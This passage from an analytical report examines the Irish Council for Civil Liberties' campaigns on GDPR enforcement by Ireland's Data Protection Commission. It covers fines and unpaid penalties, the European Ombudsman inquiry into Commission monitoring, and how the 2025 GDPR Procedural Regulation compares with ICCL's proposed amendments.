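ICCL changed its position on funding. In 2021 it had stressed that governments underfunded their regulators, but in 2023 Ryan wrote that a lack of funding did not appear to be the primary cause of the problem. Regulators in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) had a combined budget of €337.6 million in 2022, twice as much as in 2016. Ireland's budget had grown from under €5 million to €23 million over the same period, which made it the fifth largest and nearly equal to that of France. Yet Ryan counted 54 investigation decisions by the French regulator and eight by the DPC.

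The new position fits the evidence on Ireland better than the old one, but this may not be true for every country. Ten national regulators still had less than €2 million a year. Large inquiries can last several years, so extra money may take a long time to affect the figures. The register is a weak basis for comparing countries, because regulators choose what to put in it. Ryan found only ten investigation decisions for Spain, although the Spanish regulator had sent out 41 drafts by May 2021.

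### Fewer rulings against Ireland since 2023

After the Meta transfers case, the EDPB ruled against one more Irish draft decision, in August 2023, over TikTok's treatment of children. The DPC fined TikTok €345 million the following month. In October 2023, the EDPB adopted an urgent decision on Meta at the request of Norway's regulator, under the emergency procedure that Hamburg's regulator had tried without success in 2021. The April 2026 version of the EDPB's *Consistency* page lists no binding decision after that.

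In December 2024 the Data Protection Commission (2024) fined Meta €251 million over a data breach that Meta had reported in September 2018. In April 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million for transferring users' data to China, after the other regulators had reached consensus on its draft decision, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025*.

The most likely reason for the change is that the DPC learned from the earlier rulings and now proposes outcomes that its peers will accept. Its draft fine of €530 million is far higher than the €30 million to €50 million it had proposed for WhatsApp. But the other regulators may also have become less willing to object, and the public record is not enough to tell the two explanations apart. Either way, ICCL's rate covers the years up to 2023 and is a poor guide to the DPC today.

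The DPC now accounts for most GDPR fines by value, with 87% of the EU total in 2023. Most of that came from the €1.2 billion Meta fine, which the DPC had not wanted to impose, so the share reflects the EDPB's severity at least as much as the DPC's.

Its output in 2025 looks modest by comparison. The Data Protection Commission (2026) reported concluding 208 cross-border complaints as lead authority, 43% more than the year before, and four large inquiries. Only the TikTok inquiry concerned a technology company, while the other three concerned an Irish government department, a Dublin education body and the University of Limerick. TikTok was fined €530 million, and the year's other fines totalled about €773,000.

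### Old cases and unpaid fines

Slowness remains the DPC's main weakness. On 21 September 2026, the Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google €403 million over its use of location data. Google had processed some of the data unlawfully and kept it for too long, and it had not told people clearly enough what it was doing. Consumer groups had complained about this in November 2018. The DPC opened an inquiry of its own in February 2020 and took more than six and a half years to finish it.

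The delay affected what the decision could achieve. The decision covers Google's conduct only up to 4 February 2020, and Google responded that the case was about "historical policies" it had since changed. Agustín Reyna, director general of BEUC, the European consumer organisation that coordinated the complaints, welcomed the decision but said that "late enforcement can be as harmful as no enforcement at all", according to The New Indian Express' *EU fines Google 403 million euros for location data breach* (2026). BEUC had also objected years earlier to the DPC's choice of procedure, pointing out in *Commercial surveillance by Google. Long delay in GDPR complaints* that its members were parties to the complaints but in principle not to the DPC's separate inquiry.

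In November 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) fined MTCH, the company behind the dating app Tinder, €11 million in an inquiry it had opened in January 2020. *Irish privacy watchdog seeks to finalize 'legacy' cases in 2026, commissioner says* (Newman, 2026) reported that Niamh Sweeney, who became the DPC's third commissioner in October 2025, had named clearing such "legacy" cases as a priority for the year. The Google and MTCH cases show that some of the backlog ICCL described in 2021 was still there five years later. They don't show whether the DPC has sped up, because a regulator that clears its oldest cases will report long delays for a while even if its newer work is faster.

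By September 2026 the DPC had levied about €4.5 billion in fines and companies had paid barely €20 million, less than half of one per cent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). WhatsApp therefore cannot have paid its €225 million fine of 2021. The DPC cannot collect a fine until an Irish court confirms it, and a company can delay that for years by challenging the decision. Collected fines go to the state, so the DPC gains nothing from a larger fine.

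Orders to change what a company does with data can matter more than fines, but companies can challenge these orders too. In 2025 the DPC fined TikTok and ordered it to suspend data transfers to China. By June 2026 the DPC was reconsidering the ban after a court ruling, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

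## Did the reports change EU monitoring or the GDPR procedural regulation?

ICCL's complaint to the European Ombudsman changed how the European Commission monitors data protection regulators, but the Commission disputed the data in ICCL's 2021 report. ICCL's effect on the Procedural Regulation is harder to show. Plans to reform cross-border procedure predated the report, and the Commission's proposal does not mention ICCL. Parliament's 2024 position contained a passage very close to one ICCL had drafted, but the final law left it out.

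### The Ombudsman inquiry

In 2021 ICCL wrote to the Commission to ask whether it had enough information to monitor GDPR enforcement in Ireland. The Commission answered that it had no evidence of a problem and was monitoring Ireland adequately. It added that ICCL's report contained inaccurate data and that the purpose of IMI was not to inform the public about the GDPR. The point about IMI is fair, given the EDPB's own warnings about its case counts, but if IMI could not show how Ireland was performing, the Commission needed another way to find out.

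In January 2022 ICCL complained to Emily O'Reilly, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. She opened case 97/2022/PB the next month. Her *Decision on whether the European Commission collects sufficient information* (2022) limits the inquiry to whether the Commission gathered enough facts to monitor Ireland. She did not judge the DPC or examine whether the Commission should take Ireland to court.

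ICCL argued that the Commission had to know how many cases went to Ireland, what the DPC did about them and how long each step took. The Commission first pointed to the EDPB's statistics, the DPC's annual reports and its own 2020 review of the GDPR. The European Commission's second answer, *Commission reply to the European Ombudsman* (2022), described a confidential overview of the DPC's large inquiries, which the Commission received roughly every two months. The Commission argued that this overview was more useful than statistics, because statistics cannot distinguish a simple case from one that touches on a multinational's business model. It declined to ask for everything ICCL wanted, arguing, for example, that which powers the DPC had used in big technology cases was not relevant to whether there was a "systemic failure to act".

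O'Reilly's decision of 19 December 2022 favoured the Commission, but only because of the overview. She found the practice of obtaining it "appropriate and in line with good administration", and wrote that without it she would have had "serious doubts" about the Commission's information. She also agreed with ICCL that the Commission should be expected to hold the facts ICCL had listed. She suggested that the DPC fill in a standard table giving, for each case, the company, the other regulators concerned, the dates of the main steps and the measures taken. The table would also show when a complaint had led the DPC to open its own inquiry, so that the Commission could follow what happened to the complaint.

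According to ICCL (2023), the Commission had received only two of these overviews before the inquiry opened, one in October 2021 and one in December, both after ICCL had raised the lack of data. At ICCL's request, O'Reilly corrected her decision in March 2023 so that it no longer called the practice "established", but she did not change her finding. The DPC said it had been sending such reports since 2019 to the EDPB, where the Commission is an observer. The Commission may therefore have seen much of this information earlier without asking for it.

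### Reports every two months

In January 2023 the Commission asked every national regulator to report every two months on its large cross-border investigations, with the dates of key steps and the measures taken. The Irish Times' *Data regulators told to provide regular reports on big tech investigations* says the Ombudsman's office linked the change to her inquiry. This is the clearest effect of ICCL's campaign, because each step from its complaint to the new practice is on record. The figures in ICCL's 2021 report mattered less, because the Ombudsman cited the report as background without checking its numbers and also relied on concerns that public bodies and other organisations had raised.

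The Commission was already pressing Ireland in private. ICCL obtained briefing notes for a December 2021 meeting between Didier Reynders, the justice commissioner, and Ireland's justice minister. In them, Reynders was advised to say that it was "essential" for the DPC to deliver on its Meta cases, and reminded that he had told the European Parliament that "pointing the finger" at individual regulators was not constructive. The next month he publicly defended the DPC's caution over Facebook. By May 2022, his notes for a meeting with Helen Dixon included a suggestion to urge her to move quickly to dispel the "negative narrative" about enforcement. ICCL was one of many contributors to that narrative.

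ICCL did not think the new reports went far enough, and on 26 April 2023 it complained to the Ombudsman again, this time about all member states. It pointed out that the Commission had no such reports from countries other than Ireland for the GDPR's first 56 months. Birgit Sippel, a member of the European Parliament, had raised this with Reynders at ICCL's request, and he had answered that there would be "no retroactive collection". ICCL said the gap for Ireland was 41 months, ending in October 2022, but 41 months from May 2018 ends in October 2021, when the first overview arrived.

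ICCL's objection about settlements was more serious than the one about old data. The reports cover only what a regulator classes as a large investigation, so a complaint that the DPC settles never appears in them, even if it points to a wider problem. ICCL wanted the Ombudsman to find maladministration by the Commission and make it close this gap.

ICCL got the extra Irish commissioners it had asked for but not an independent review. The infringement proceedings the Commission listed for the Ombudsman in 2022 concerned Belgium, Slovenia, Finland and Sweden, not Ireland.

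### Where the Procedural Regulation came from

The Commission had identified differences in national procedure as a problem in its 2020 review of the GDPR, and in March 2021 Parliament asked it to look into them. ICCL's report came out six months later. In April 2022 the regulators agreed to draw up a list of procedural points that EU law could harmonise, and the EDPB sent it to the Commission that October.

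The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) on 4 July 2023. Its explanatory memorandum credits the 2020 review, the EDPB's list, the Commission's own monitoring, two expert groups and 73 responses to a call for evidence, but does not name ICCL. The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) also traces the proposal to the EDPB's list and to input from stakeholders and member states. ICCL had sent the Commission its views on the new rules, so it may have had some influence as one of many contributors. Its figures could have appeared in an impact assessment, but the Commission did not carry one out, reasoning that the proposal left people's rights and companies' duties under the GDPR unchanged.

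ICCL mainly complained that the DPC did not produce decisions, whereas the Commission thought that regulators cooperated too little before the lead authority sent out its draft, so too many disagreements ended up with the EDPB. The Commission's main remedy was therefore a "summary of key issues", which the lead authority would send to the others early in an investigation so they could comment on its direction. The Commission set few deadlines for the investigation itself.

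Regulators supported the idea of a law, but the Commission did not take up everything on the EDPB's list. It left some points to national law or to the lead authority's discretion. Some member states feared that the new law would interfere with their general rules for administrative procedures, so the Commission limited its changes to cross-border cases.

### ICCL's amendments

ICCL tried to influence the proposal before it came out. On 19 June 2023 it sent the Commission an opinion it had commissioned from Timelex, a Brussels law firm, on whether complainants should be full parties to a case. ICCL's *Legal opinion* (2023) summarises the argument that complainants should be able to answer what the company tells the regulator, because the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees good administration and equal treatment, and that hearing only the company would leave the regulator with poorer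 information. Timelex added that the Commission could not legally propose such a far-reaching restriction without an impact assessment. Twenty-five other organisations, including BEUC and the digital rights network EDRi, signed the covering letter, ICCL's *Legal opinion on the status of complainants* (2023).

The proposal came out two weeks later with no impact assessment, and it gave companies much stronger rights than complainants. A company could see the file, while a complainant had to sign a promise to keep the preliminary findings secret before commenting on a non-confidential version of them.

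*Correcting flaws in the Commission's proposal* (Ryan, 2023) responded on 24 October with detailed amendments for four flaws. The proposal shut complainants out of most of the process. It restricted other regulators' access and influence but set no strict deadlines for the lead authority. It let the lead authority settle major cases without investigating them. It also let that authority remove documents from the file and stopped regulators from using evidence from one case in another. ICCL sent the amendments to Parliament and to the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate EU laws.

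The European Parliament adopted its position, *Laying down additional procedural rules* (2024), on 10 April 2024. It was much closer to ICCL's demands than the Commission's proposal had been, but the final law moved back towards the Commission's position on several points.

| Issue | ICCL, October 2023 | Proposal, July 2023 | Parliament, April 2024 | Final law, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complainants | Full parties, with access to the file throughout | May comment on preliminary findings and before a rejection; limited access to documents | Parties, with a right to be heard and to see the file | May comment on preliminary findings and before a rejection; may see the file if the decision could harm their interests |
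| Other regulators | Full file within a week of its opening; no page limit on objections | Relevant information at the "earliest convenience"; objections of three pages, or six in complex cases | Immediate remote access to the full file | Relevant information within a week, in a shared electronic file; no page limit |
| Deadline for a draft decision | 9 months, plus 6 in exceptional cases | None | 9 months, with limited extensions | 15 months, plus up to 12 in exceptional cases; 12 months for simple cases |
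| Settlement without investigation | Only by explicit agreement, with limits for repeat offenders and wider problems | Allowed; a month's silence counts as consent | Only by explicit agreement; other regulators may object | Allowed for complaints about individual rights if the infringement has ended; four weeks' silence counts as consent |

Most of the overlap between the ICCL's text and Parliament's could reflect agreement rather than influence, since many groups wanted stronger rights for complainants. Both texts allowed nine months for a draft decision, but the Commission had already used that figure for an earlier step in uncontested cases.

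The passage on settlements is harder to explain in this way. Ryan wanted to allow a settlement only if the company was not a "repeat offender" and "has not been the subject of a large number of other amicable resolutions". He also wanted to consider whether the "broad subject matter" of the complaint could affect many other people. Parliament's text lists the same three points in the same order and almost the same words. Its adopted amendments do not give sources, and Ryan credited the EDPB's guidelines for ICCL's position on settlements, so Parliament and ICCL may both have drawn on the guidelines. But the most likely explanation is that someone in Parliament worked from ICCL's draft.

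ICCL meant the three points as limits on settling complaints, but Parliament made them only reasons for a lead authority to open its own investigation, which it could still choose not to do. The final law drops the list. It says only that resolving a complaint does not stop the lead authority from using its powers on the same subject, and mentions "systemic or repetitive infringements" as an example. The Commission's proposal had already used that phrase.

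### Objections from business

Business groups opposed the changes Parliament was considering. IAB Europe (2024), which represents digital advertisers, warned that the committee's draft report could hinder a consistent and fair complaints process. DOT Europe (2024), an internet industry group, commissioned a legal analysis from Yann Padova, a former secretary-general of the French regulator. He argued that the changes threatened the rights of companies under investigation, conflicted with the GDPR and discouraged early settlement.

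The worry about companies' rights has some basis, because only the company faces a fine and it must be able to defend itself. But this is more a reason to protect the company's rights than to limit the complainant's. The objection about settlements is more practical, since a company has less reason to settle quickly if the regulator may investigate anyway. ICCL would answer that this is the intended effect for a company with hundreds of similar complaints.

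Parliament adopted its 2024 position by 329 votes to 213, with 79 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs adopt position on additional procedural rules for 'GDPR' negotiations*. Negotiators from Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 16 June 2025. Parliament approved it that October by a much wider margin, 533 votes to 43, with 68 abstentions, Agence Europe reported. The two institutions formally adopted the law on 26 November 2025.

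### What the final law changes

The final text, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Laying down additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025), sets a deadline for draft decisions, the lack of which was the central weakness ICCL had identified. A lead authority must normally produce a draft within 15 months of confirming that it is in charge, and can extend this once, by up to 12 months, if the case is exceptionally complex. The WhatsApp draft of December 2020 took just over two years, so it would have missed the basic deadline but met the extended one.

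It is unclear how the deadline applies to an inquiry that a regulator opens on its own initiative. The deadline runs from when the lead authority confirms its role after receiving a complaint, or from when the EDPB settles a dispute about who should lead. An own-initiative inquiry need not involve either step. The DPC's WhatsApp and Google location inquiries were both own-initiative, so this could matter a great deal for the largest cases.

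Missing the deadline has limited consequences. A late decision is still valid. A complainant who sues a regulator for failing to handle a complaint can rely on the delay, and the court must take it into account. Another regulator that had warned of a need to protect people can take provisional measures in its own country without proving urgency, but only if the lead authority extended the deadline and then missed it. That regulator must still justify the urgency of any final measures, which Hamburg's regulator failed to do in 2021.

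Other regulators will also have a say much earlier. The lead authority must send them its summary of key issues within three months and respond to their comments. If they cannot agree on the scope of an investigation based on a complaint, the lead authority must ask the EDPB to decide, without waiting for a draft decision. This is an improvement, but the idea came from the Commission's proposal, and it does not cover own-initiative inquiries. The drawback is that regulators can object to the agreed scope later only in limited circumstances.

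ICCL got less of what it wanted on settlements. The new "early resolution" procedure covers complaints about individual rights, such as access to data or its erasure. A regulator can close a complaint if it has evidence that the infringement has ended and the complainant does not object within four weeks. The local regulator can close it without sending it to the lead authority. If the lead authority closes it, it must circulate a draft decision, but other regulators cannot object to the draft. The law does not mention amicable settlements, and it requires every complaint to end in a decision that someone can challenge in court. That is hard to reconcile with Ireland's practice of treating a settled complaint as withdrawn, and the courts may have to decide whether the practice can continue.

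The law also requires the EDPB to publish yearly statistics on cross-border enforcement, including the number of complaints, cases opened and cases concluded, and the average duration of concluded cases. ICCL had asked for similar figures in 2021. However, the law does not require a breakdown by country, and without one, readers cannot use the figures to judge Ireland. The average duration also excludes cases that are still open.

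The final text disappointed campaigners. During the negotiations, a joint letter published by EDRi (2025) had asked for complainants and companies to have equal rights to be heard and equal access to files. The regulation does not go that far, stating that the two "are not in the same procedural situation". EDRi's *A missed opportunity for enforcement* (2025) acknowledged some improvements but warned that the law could entrench old problems and create new ones. The uncertainty over own-initiative inquiries and settlements lends some support to that warning. However, the final text drops the secrecy promise that the Commission wanted complainants to sign, and they remain complainants if a regulator deals with their complaint in its own inquiry. BEUC's members lacked such a clear role in the Google case.

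The new regulation will not help with the DPC's old cases. Pingen (2026), in *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*, notes that it applies from 2 April 2027, and its rules on investigations cover only complaints and inquiries that begin after it starts to apply. For a complaint lodged in April 2027, it could take about 12 weeks to send it to the lead authority and confirm that authority's role. With a full extension, the draft decision would then be due around September 2029.
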